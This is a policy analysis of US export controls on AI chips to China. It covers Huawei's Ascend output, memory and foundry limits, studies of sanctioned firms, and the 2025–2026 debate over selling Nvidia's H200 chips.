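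The last test, whether Chinese companies made the factory's machines, is the hardest to pass. SMIC and CXMT have bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment and still import specialised chemicals, according to Patel and colleagues. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, some of which it may still legally buy. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Chinese suppliers are making progress with other equipment. Naura, for example, presented a copper-bonding machine in March 2026.

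In September 2026, Huawei said its new phone processor was free of US-made components, according to *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026). This claim is easy to confuse with the fourth test, but a chip could be free of US-made components even if SMIC made it with American machines.

| Chip | Designed in China | Compute dies made in China | Chinese memory | Only Chinese tools |
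|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | Yes | Some, but none of the samples known by April 2025 | Probably not | No |
| Ascend 910C | Yes | Some, but none of the samples known by October 2025 | Not in the TechInsights samples | No |
| Ascend 950PR | Yes | Probably | Probably, but not HBM | Very unlikely |
| Ascend 950DT | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Very unlikely |
| Ascend 960DT (due in 2027) | Yes | Probably | Unknown, may vary by customer | Very unlikely |
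| Cambricon's chips | Yes | At least some, by SMIC | Unknown | No |
| MetaX C600 | Yes | Reportedly | Reportedly | Very unlikely |
| Kunlunxin's chips | Yes | Not those from Samsung | Unknown | No |
| T-Head Zhenwu M890 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Very unlikely |
| Enflame's chips | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Very unlikely |

A teardown can answer the second and third questions for the samples a laboratory opens. It can't answer the fourth, because a finished die doesn't show which machine printed it. To identify the machine, analysts have to rely on their knowledge of each foundry and on equipment makers' sales.

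Other chips in an AI system may also be foreign. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made Huawei's newest server processor and the network switch chips in Huawei's large systems. If so, even an Ascend chip with Chinese-made dies and memory could run in a system that depends on TSMC.

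## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese chip production

To judge how much the export controls have held Chinese companies back, analysts have to compare the number and quality of chips those companies make now with what they would have made without the controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so analysts estimate it from older Chinese plans, production models and studies of firms affected by earlier controls. Huawei's newest chips still depend on foreign machines, but that doesn't show how large the controls' effect has been.

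### Why rising output does not answer the question

Huawei shipped about 500,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and about 800,000 in 2025. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the controls, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere and Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, traces that policy to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 roadmap then set market-share targets for Chinese chipmaking machines. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes a national chip policy from 2014. All three predate the current era of US chip controls, which began in April 2018 with restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

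A fall in output can be just as misleading. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell write in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that China's total chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, following the controls. But the main controls began in October of that year, so they can explain little of the fall.

The controls also lower output by cutting Chinese companies' supplies, but raise it by keeping out their strongest competitor. Suppose that without controls, Chinese factories could make 2 million AI chips a year, but customers ordered only 300,000 because they preferred Nvidia. If controls cut the factories' capacity to 800,000 and kept Nvidia out, and customers then bought all 800,000, output would nearly triple even though capacity had fallen by 60%.

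The answer also depends on what counts as a Chinese chip. Without the limits on foundries, Huawei would probably have kept ordering from TSMC, as it did until 2020. Its chips would be better, but SMIC might be making fewer of them. The controls may therefore have worsened the chips that Chinese companies design while increasing the number made in China.

### Four controls with different effects

| Control | Effect on supply | Effect on incentives |
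|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Holds SMIC to processes of the 5- to 7-nanometre class | Gives Chinese toolmakers customers willing to try their machines |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Limits the number of fast AI chips | Gives CXMT buyers even while its yields are low |
| Foundry services | Cuts designers off from TSMC and Samsung | Sends their orders to SMIC |
| Finished AI chips | No direct effect on Chinese production | Sends demand and revenue to Chinese designers |

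Only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on wafers. Allen cites a Reuters report that the US persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel an export licence for an EUV machine that SMIC was due to receive. Without EUV, SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. According to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026), SMIC's yields are getting worse as it moves to four passes.

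Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best process in volume production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips has about 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser, yet Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970 four times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic. Without gains from better circuit design, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950 (4 ÷ 1.2). Even with unchanged yields, the same number of wafers would then make less than a third as many 970s as 950s.

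AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) suggests that if the EUV sale had gone ahead, SMIC would probably have bought many more machines with state support and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. In this scenario, CXMT would also have had better tools and an easier path to leading HBM. The first step is plausible, since the sale had been arranged. The rest is much less certain, because Samsung and Intel have had EUV machines for years without catching up with TSMC.

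The effect on other chipmaking equipment is harder to see. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a study from the South Korean economic institute KIEP, found that China's equipment imports fell by 32.5% after October 2022. The fall was largest in regions with advanced or foreign-owned factories, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, so that figure overstates the loss to Chinese companies. Imports from the Netherlands rose. Allen found that the six largest foreign toolmakers' revenue from China kept growing through 2024, most likely because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines, which can hide the effect of a control for years. In July 2024 the heads of the toolmakers ASML and ASM expected purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought.

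The limits on HBM had a similarly delayed effect. Chinese companies rushed to buy HBM before the compliance deadline, so the controls began to limit production only as that stockpile ran down.

Without the export control on HBM, Huawei would have more of it, but a worldwide shortage would still limit its supply. SemiAnalysis forecasts that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, but at most 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. That gap overstates the control's effect, because 5 million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks, three times the Chinese stockpile, and Huawei would have to outbid Nvidia for them. An analyst told the Economic Observer that Nvidia and foreign cloud companies had already reserved nearly all the HBM3E that foreign makers will produce in 2027.

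The limits on foundries have had a clearer effect on quality than on quantity. Huawei's move from TSMC's dies to smaller ones from SMIC left the 950 about 30% slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic, though Huawei also redesigned the chip. The effect on quantity was much smaller until recently because Huawei got millions of TSMC dies through Sophgo. Its 2025 output therefore partly reflects poor US enforcement of the limits.

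Restrictions on finished chips, by contrast, encourage Chinese production. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips spend more on Chinese ones, and designers can use the money for research. But while HBM limits production, the extra demand mostly raises prices, as with the Ascend 950DT in 2026, and helps pay for capacity that arrives later.

Chinese companies gain only part of the sales that American companies lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in the chip trade between the US and China. In its model, American companies lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, while mainland Chinese companies gain $9 billion and South Korean companies gain $21 billion. The Chinese share would probably be higher for AI chips alone, because US controls also stop foreign suppliers from filling the gap.

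### The argument that controls sped up localisation

Shivakumar and colleagues argue that the controls got Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and machines, which Beijing's subsidies had not done. The government had pressed them to do so for decades, but they preferred foreign products because those were better. Once they risked being cut off, they had their own reason to switch. Chinese toolmakers could then test their machines in working factories, find the faults and improve them.

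Even the threat of controls can encourage localisation. Allen cites a report that the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time in 2019 on removing American technology, and that YMTC formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was reacting to what had happened to ZTE.

Shivakumar and colleagues report that Chinese toolmakers supplied about 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, exceeding the government's 30% target for 2025. Their share reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, which carve and add layers of material. An analyst at the research firm TrendForce told Electronics360 that a company now needs to use a minimum share of Chinese equipment to get government permission to build a new factory.

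The market-share figures are less conclusive than they look. Allen calculated a Chinese share of 9.6% for 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%. If either is comparable with the 25% for 2024, the share rose by at least two thirds in a year. More likely, the sources define the market differently. Chinese machines are also used mostly for older chips, as Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge. They accept that the controls have, for now, largely kept China from going beyond 7 nanometres.

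Allen also disputes that the controls caused the growth. Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers was already rising very fast before the controls, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. One possible explanation is that the early controls made Chinese companies keener to use local tools but did not cut off foreign help. The 2022 controls then stopped American experts and parts suppliers from helping Chinese toolmakers. But the data leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, which are among the most important companies for this question.

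Chinese companies have also come to dominate solar cells and become very competitive in electric cars, although the US did not restrict the technology for either. Allen uses these cases to argue that technological complexity predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does. He also argues that foreign sales would not weaken Beijing's resolve to develop its own technology. If the US offered China nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own. The example is persuasive about the government, but only states buy submarines, and Shivakumar and colleagues' argument depends on commercial buyers, who might have kept choosing foreign chips and tools.

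Some people in the Chinese industry think localisation will now continue whatever Washington does. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that the trend was "unstoppable" and that the gap with the leading foreign processes was no longer wide, as Ma reported. If the trend is unstoppable, the controls may have sped up localisation in the past, but tightening them now would add little incentive, and relaxing them would not restore the old preference for foreign suppliers.

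### The argument that controls slowed China down

Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete but have not stopped its progress. Its evidence is strongest where it can link a design choice to an input Huawei lacks, such as the 950's smaller dies or the 950PR's slow memory. A company with free access to TSMC and SK Hynix would have had little reason to make either choice.

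Huawei's plan to stack compute dies fits the same explanation, because the controls restrict the machines that print smaller transistors but not most of the machines that bond two layers. Epoch AI expects controlled tools to matter more when Huawei tries to stack three or more layers, because some of the machines that make vertical connections through the silicon are restricted.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but that figure does not show how much of the gap the export controls caused. AMD can use TSMC and foreign HBM and still sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so Huawei would probably trail Nvidia without the controls too, though by less.

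AI Frontiers at least compares China's chip production with what it might have been without the controls, but it relied on the US government's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, and later estimates are about four times as high. Its conclusion that China was a "marginal producer" is easier to defend for compute dies made in China than for finished Huawei chips, many of which contained dies made by TSMC.

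Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies, told DW that China faced a "brick wall" of technological limits and sanctions and might need about a decade to catch up (*China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry*, 2026).

### Studies of Chinese firms

Economists have tried to measure how controls affect individual companies, mostly using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change at affected firms with the change at similar unaffected firms over the same period, which removes influences common to both groups, such as a general rise in demand.

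| Study | Control | Firms | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 limits on exports with military uses | Importers of restricted goods | R&D spending up 49.1%, patent applications up 41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Same | Chinese suppliers of those goods | Related patent applications up 361% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Listed firms | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
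| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 listed firms | Revenue down 58%, assets down 36%, jobs down 33% |

The US had planned to restrict 77 categories of goods under the 2007 rule but dropped 18 before it took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of the restricted goods from the US fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average, and these firms replaced only part of the loss from other countries. They also spent more on research and filed more patents, and the effect grew over time.

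The comparison may be flawed. The US chose which goods to keep on the list mainly for their military usefulness, and Beijing had begun a large technology programme in 2006. If Beijing gave more money to militarily useful technology, the affected firms might have increased their research even without the US rule. Liu and colleagues found the response mainly among firms not owned by the state, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

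Studies of the Entity List find more damage. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared listed firms with others that had a similar patent history. It found a fall in patents, which came entirely from listed firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Patents fell less at firms that had the most patents in their industry, so the average may overstate the effect on a company like Huawei.

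*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024. The fall in revenue grew from 35% in the first year after a firm was put on a U.S. export control list to 82% in the fifth, and revenue fell sooner at electronics and computer firms. The study found no significant effect on solvency, but only 149 of 1,227 listed firms had enough data, and these could not include firms that closed soon after listing. Customers may also have moved to unlisted Chinese rivals, in which case China as a whole lost less revenue than the listed firms did.

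The studies conflict less than they appear to. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and Liu and colleagues found that it rose much more among suppliers of restricted goods. In the chip industry, this would mean the controls hurt companies such as Huawei and SMIC but help the Chinese companies that make their tools and materials. But Albertson and colleagues cite several other papers in which the targeted firms themselves increased their research or patenting, so the effect on those firms is still uncertain.

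Patents are also a poor measure of chip output, since a company can patent a machine years before it works in a factory. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, compared with other fields. It suggested that Chinese companies were filing less abroad because they expected to sell less there. A fall in their foreign patents may therefore reflect lower expected sales as well as fewer inventions.

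None of these studies measures the effect of the 2022 controls on AI chip production. The 2007 rule covered a wide range of goods, many of them much easier to replace than an EUV machine, and each Entity List entry restricts only one company. The results can help predict who will respond to controls and how, but they can't be used to calculate how many more Ascend chips Huawei would have made without the 2022 controls.

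### The first weeks of the November 2026 foundry limits

The foundry limits that took effect on 19 November 2026 have reduced access to foreign factories, but no production figures yet show by how much. Designers can still have chips made abroad if BIS had already classified them as uncontrolled, while new chips without a classification have to wait. The Economic Observer reported that ASR Microelectronics could continue production at TSMC because its chips already had this classification. SigmaStar, which makes chips for security cameras, told investors on 23 November that its production was normal for the same reason.

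The pause at TSMC reportedly also threatens many chips that have nothing to do with AI, including chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Advanced phone processors are among the most exposed. Chips for fast optical links also lost the transistor-count exemption, although they have only a few billion transistors.

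Some designers are considering backup versions of their chips for Chinese factories, which have little spare capacity. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter, before the rule. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, ran at 102.9%, and its chairman estimated that it had to leave at least half of its orders unfilled. The Economic Observer's sources did not expect advanced capacity to start growing significantly until the second half of 2027. Until then, phone chips that move from TSMC to SMIC may use wafers that would otherwise go to AI chips.

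SMIC had also slowed its own trial and development production in the third quarter to fill urgent orders. If it does so again to serve customers returning from TSMC, it could delay the improvements that localisation requires. A foundry limit can therefore reduce supply from abroad and slow progress in China in the short run, even if it later encourages SMIC to build more factories.

The first useful production figures will probably come in the second quarter of 2027, because wafers already in production take months to become finished chips and some designers have large stocks.

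### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Chinese lithography machines would provide the clearest test of whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers, because Beijing set target dates for the machines before the current controls began. According to Allen, the 2015 targets were immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Immersion machines, which SMIC needs for its 7-nanometre processes, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. If Chinese companies supply EUV machines for volume production before 2030, that would support the view that the controls sped them up. Epoch AI expects these machines only after 2030, which would be later than the target Beijing set before the controls.

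Reports of progress often concern simpler machines or prototypes. Ma cites SMEE's statement that its lithography machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories, but these are "dry" machines, which print coarser lines than immersion ones. Shivakumar and colleagues say that former ASML engineers reportedly built an EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory with parts from older ASML machines. One prototype that depends on such parts does not show that China can make dozens of EUV machines.

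HBM yields could show sooner whether the controls have slowed production. If CXMT meets its reported yield target for the second quarter of 2027, less than a year after starting mass production, its yields will have improved unusually fast. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly took about two years to reach their current yields.

Huawei's output after its foreign stocks run out will test both arguments more directly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory, mostly the slower kind, is enough for only about 990,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips expected in 2026. If Huawei makes fewer than a million chips in 2027, or maintains its output only by making more chips with slow memory, the HBM control is still limiting it. If it makes well over 1.5 million, mostly with Chinese HBM, domestic production will have replaced the lost supply much faster than Epoch AI expects.

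## How estimates of Chinese chips are used to decide what to sell China

A president can relax export controls on finished chips far faster than a country can build a chip factory. The Trump administration changed its policy on selling Nvidia chips to China several times in 2025 and 2026. Supporters and opponents of the sales both relied on estimates of what Huawei could make.

### From the H20 to the H200

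In April 2025, the US stopped exports of the H20, a chip whose fast memory suits it to running models, and in July it allowed them again (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). Feith handled technology policy on Trump's National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

Between those two decisions, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress he estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If all of them were 910Cs, their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of about 160,000 H20s. The administration allowed H20 sales a month later. If it believed Kessler's estimate, it had reason to expect those sales to greatly increase China's capacity for running models.

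Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, since China was too short of computing power to refuse any.

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to selected Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Its memory is 20% faster than that of the B30A, a version of the newer Blackwell chip that Trump had declined to let Nvidia sell to China.

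Bloomberg reported that White House officials had considered estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72 and that Huawei's production capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted both estimates in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, replied that the Huawei system needed more than five times as many chips and that a country's total computing power mattered more than the speed of one system. He also doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all", without foreign parts. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026, the day the new licensing rule took effect.

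Epoch AI later estimated 2026 production at about 1.5 million Ascend chips, including about 430,000 910Cs, so "a few million" 910Cs was several times too high as a production forecast. The officials may have used a figure that didn't account for the memory shortage, like SemiAnalysis's upper figure of more than 5 million. Moolenaar's doubts now look too strong as well, although some of the 910Cs made in 2026 probably still contain TSMC dies.

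### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these chips. Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 GB/s, is well within both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the US when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot use the rule to sell a new design. The exporter has to provide nine certifications, which cover these points:

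- The exporter reports the chip's specifications and how many it has shipped to US customers.
- The sale will not delay any US order or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers since the product's launch, measured by TPP.
- The chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and barred organisations will not get remote access.
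- The buyer screens its customers and describes its physical security.
- The exporter lists the intended remote users in China and seven other countries.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the US.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US first. BIS still presumes that it will refuse sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

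The cap on export volume is tied to American purchases, and none of the conditions depends on how many chips China makes. McGuire's figures imply that Nvidia made about 2.25 million AI chips in 2024 and, in 2025, 900,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If all of those had been H200s for US customers, the cap would have allowed about 1.6 million exports. Many were other models or went to other countries, so the real limit was probably far lower unless Nvidia sold many more H200s in the US in 2026.

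Actual sales never came close to it. Commerce approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, but in July Kessler called the quantity shipped "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). He did not rule out further sales. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argued that even small sales were a serious risk.

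Beijing was partly responsible for the low numbers. Before the rule came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing kept discouraging purchases after Washington offered a much better chip, which makes McGuire's explanation of the H20 refusal less convincing. Feith suggested that some officials in Beijing wanted to make Chinese developers rely on Huawei. Others may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or may have known that Chinese companies could already get better chips by smuggling or renting.

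### The position in December 2026

By late 2026 the administration was divided over the chips that reached China without a licence. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November. Their sources said Lutnick had repeatedly delayed the action, warning that it would "start a trade war with China". A Commerce spokesperson denied part of the account. If the account is right, both relations with Beijing and estimates of Chinese capability influenced these decisions.

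The November rule on data centres and foundries followed within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). But on 29 November Kevin Hassett, another of Trump's economic advisers, said the US would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and would apply stricter procedures to sales of the next generation (Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026)).

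Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to advanced chip sales "slammed shut". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Huang did not ask for more sales to China in the statement.

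Nvidia had already halted shipments of its Hopper chips. In its forecast for the quarter, it assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Foreign availability

An export control achieves little if the target country can get comparable goods elsewhere. US law calls this foreign availability. A 1977 statute (U.S. House of Representatives archives) already dealt with goods available abroad in significant quantities and comparable quality, though the president could still control them if national security required it. The 2018 export control act (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019) includes a milder policy statement that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective.

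The detailed test is in BIS's regulations. CustomsMobile's *Criteria* lists four conditions, all of which must hold before BIS can recommend a finding of foreign availability:

- The country can actually obtain the item.
- The source is outside the US.
- The quantity is large enough to make the control ineffective.
- The quality is comparable.

Under BIS's definitions, goods made in the target country itself count towards a claim of foreign availability, so Huawei's Ascend chips are eligible. Makers' catalogues, trade articles and photographs can be evidence (GPO, 2013). But BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768* states that one such example is usually not enough, so Huawei's roadmap alone would be weak evidence.

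This procedure probably did not bind the officials who approved the H200. It applies to controls imposed for "national security", while the January rule amends a section on "regional stability" and contains no finding on foreign availability. But the officials reportedly considered two estimates, one of system performance and one of production, which correspond to the procedure's tests of quality and quantity.

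The answer on quality depends on which Nvidia chip the Ascend has to match. The table gives each Ascend's performance as a percentage of the Nvidia chip's:

| Compared with | 910C: 16-bit arithmetic | 910C: memory speed | 950DT: 16-bit arithmetic | 950DT: memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 527% | 80% | 370% | 100% |
| H200 | 79% | 67% | 55% | 83% |
| B300 | 35% | 40% | 24% | 50% |

On paper, the 950DT is at least as good as the H20 on both measures. Neither Ascend matches the H200, and their measured performance may be worse than their specifications. McGuire did not expect Huawei to pass the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027. The 960DT is now due early that year, with a planned TPP of about 16,000 and memory twice as fast as the H200's, so Huawei could pass the H200 several months sooner.

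Huawei's estimated output of Ascend chips for 2026 has the combined arithmetic capacity of almost 6 million Nvidia H20s, but the combined memory speed of only about 960,000. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, many of them probably H20s. Huawei could therefore make enough chips to replace them for work that mostly needs arithmetic, but not for generating text, which depends more on memory speed.

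Comparing one Huawei system with one Nvidia system doesn't show the shortage of Huawei chips. If Huawei put all 430,000 910Cs into CloudMatrix 384 systems, it would have about 1,100 systems. Together, they would match the peak 16-bit speed of roughly 2,000 Nvidia racks of 72 B300s. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 would fill about 82,000 such racks.

Ascend arguably passes the test anyway. Under BIS's *Foreign availability described*, a control is ineffective if keeping it would not restrict the supply of items that contribute significantly to the target's military potential. China's armed forces could presumably get priority for Ascends, and might need only a small share of 1.5 million. Withholding H200s may therefore do little to limit military AI. But if China's military potential depends on its whole AI industry, which is short of chips, the control still restricts supply.

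### The argument for selling

Huang persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for US security, according to Caputo and Curi. The argument is that sales keep China dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing alternatives. Sacks made a similar argument about Huawei, but Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, dismissed it as a "fantasy" (BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*). In a BIS statement on the January rule, Kessler said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

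The software part of this argument is the most persuasive because it does not depend on how many chips Huawei can make. Developers with Nvidia chips keep writing for Nvidia's CUDA software, while those with Ascend chips help Huawei improve its own software, CANN. Every large model adapted to Ascend makes it easier for the next developer to switch.

But Chinese developers have kept using CUDA even though few Nvidia chips have been sold in China legally. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of the country's computing power. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips abroad. The November rule limits such rentals, so legal sales would now do more to keep developers on CUDA than a year ago. They would have less effect in state-funded data centres, which Beijing has told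 to use Chinese chips.

Supporters also argue that selling the H200 concedes little if Huawei's systems are close to Nvidia's. This argument is reasonable for sales to customers who already have a CloudMatrix 384, but not for sales to the many who cannot get enough Ascends, because an H200 would make the most difference to them.

### The argument against selling

McGuire argues that exports would give China far more computing power than Huawei can, assuming that Nvidia would send 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 2026 chips equally, each would get 750,000, nearly three times as many H200-equivalents as the world's largest AI data centre had in late 2025.

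An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 3 million of them are 3 million H100e. The comparison with Huawei depends on the estimate:

| Estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | H100e | 3 million H200s compared with that output |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, low | 140,000 | 21 times |
| Institute for Progress, high | 360,000 | 8 times |
| McGuire, median case | 650,000 | 4.6 times |
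| Epoch AI | 880,000 | 3.4 times |
| McGuire, high case | 1.3 million | 2.3 times |
| "A few million" 910Cs, taken as 3 million | 2.4 million | 1.3 times |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures Feith gave the Senate, measures output in B300s. The table counts each B300 as 2.3 H100s, based on 16-bit speed.

McGuire's conclusion holds in every row. Even if Huawei had made as many 910Cs as the White House reportedly expected, exports on this scale would have provided more computing power than Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's estimate, the best current one, puts the exports at about three and a half times Huawei's output. Counting other Chinese makers would reduce the ratio, but they are unlikely to add enough computing power to reverse the result.

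McGuire also estimated that China could not produce as much computing power in a year by itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach just 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM, so 2029 or later now looks more likely. Epoch AI's projection leaves out Ascend chips with slower memory.

The weakness of this calculation is its assumption of 3 million exports. McGuire chose that number before BIS published the cap, which probably ruled it out for 2026. If Nvidia delivered 70,000 H200s in the first half of the year, the most that its revenue figures suggest, they would equal about 8% of Huawei's estimated annual output. Actual sales are therefore too small to show much about what large exports would do.

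McGuire and Feith also dispute that chip sales would strengthen American technology overall. They argue that Chinese cloud companies could use the H200s at home and send Ascends abroad, or use American chips in subsidised data centres in other countries. Nvidia would gain sales, but American cloud companies would face new competitors. The January rule limits the use of American chips in these overseas data centres by keeping the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China.

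### Whether sales would slow Huawei

H200 sales can displace Huawei's Ascend chips only if Huawei has more chips than it can sell. In 2026, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output, and customers are waiting for Ascends. A company that bought an H200 would have freed an Ascend for another buyer. Nearly every H200 would therefore have added to China's computing power until imports met the unfilled demand.

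Even if 3 million H200s had displaced all of Huawei's 2026 output, China would still have gained a net 2.1 million H100e or so. The H200s would also have contained about 420 million GB of HBM, twice China's entire stockpile of foreign HBM. The US does not allow China to buy that memory separately.

Competition could still hurt Huawei by lowering prices. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT sharply in 2026, which would have been harder if customers could easily buy H200s. If Huawei's AI chip revenue is $12 billion a year, a 20% price cut would cost it $2.4 billion, about a third of what SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Losing that revenue could delay new factories or chip designs. But Huawei could not quickly get more HBM by spending more, and Beijing could replace the lost revenue with subsidies.

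Sacks's argument may become stronger later in the decade. If Chinese memory production grows as planned, Huawei will need more buyers, and customers who had stayed with Nvidia would be harder to win. But the argument also requires Beijing to let Chinese customers keep buying Nvidia's chips. Beijing's resistance to the H200 suggests that it thinks sales could harm Chinese chip makers, which supports part of Sacks's reasoning. It also suggests that Beijing would limit imports before they did much harm.

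### Interests behind the estimates

Nvidia has the clearest financial interest. At an assumed $25,000 each, 3 million H200s would bring in $75 billion, and the US government's 25% share would be almost $19 billion. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to late October 2026, so it can grow without China, but the sales would still equal about two months of that revenue.

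Chinese chip makers benefit from protection against Nvidia and from a reputation for catching up with it, but they have a reason to play down their progress when Washington is considering tighter controls. In his letter, Moolenaar accuses Huawei of promoting the 910C as a genuine rival to Nvidia's chips, but he also cites a Reuters article in which Huawei's chief executive reportedly said the US was exaggerating Huawei's achievements. Chinese state media also have a reason to portray controls as futile. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quoted experts who thought American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips.

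American officials and former officials have tended to use the estimate that suits their position:

| Speaker | Position | Estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | Controls were limiting Huawei | At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 |
| White House officials, December 2025 | Allow H200 sales | "A few million" 910Cs in 2026 | About 430,000 |
| Feith, June 2026 | Tighten controls | 140,000 to 360,000 H100e in 2026 | Perhaps 370,000 in the first half alone |

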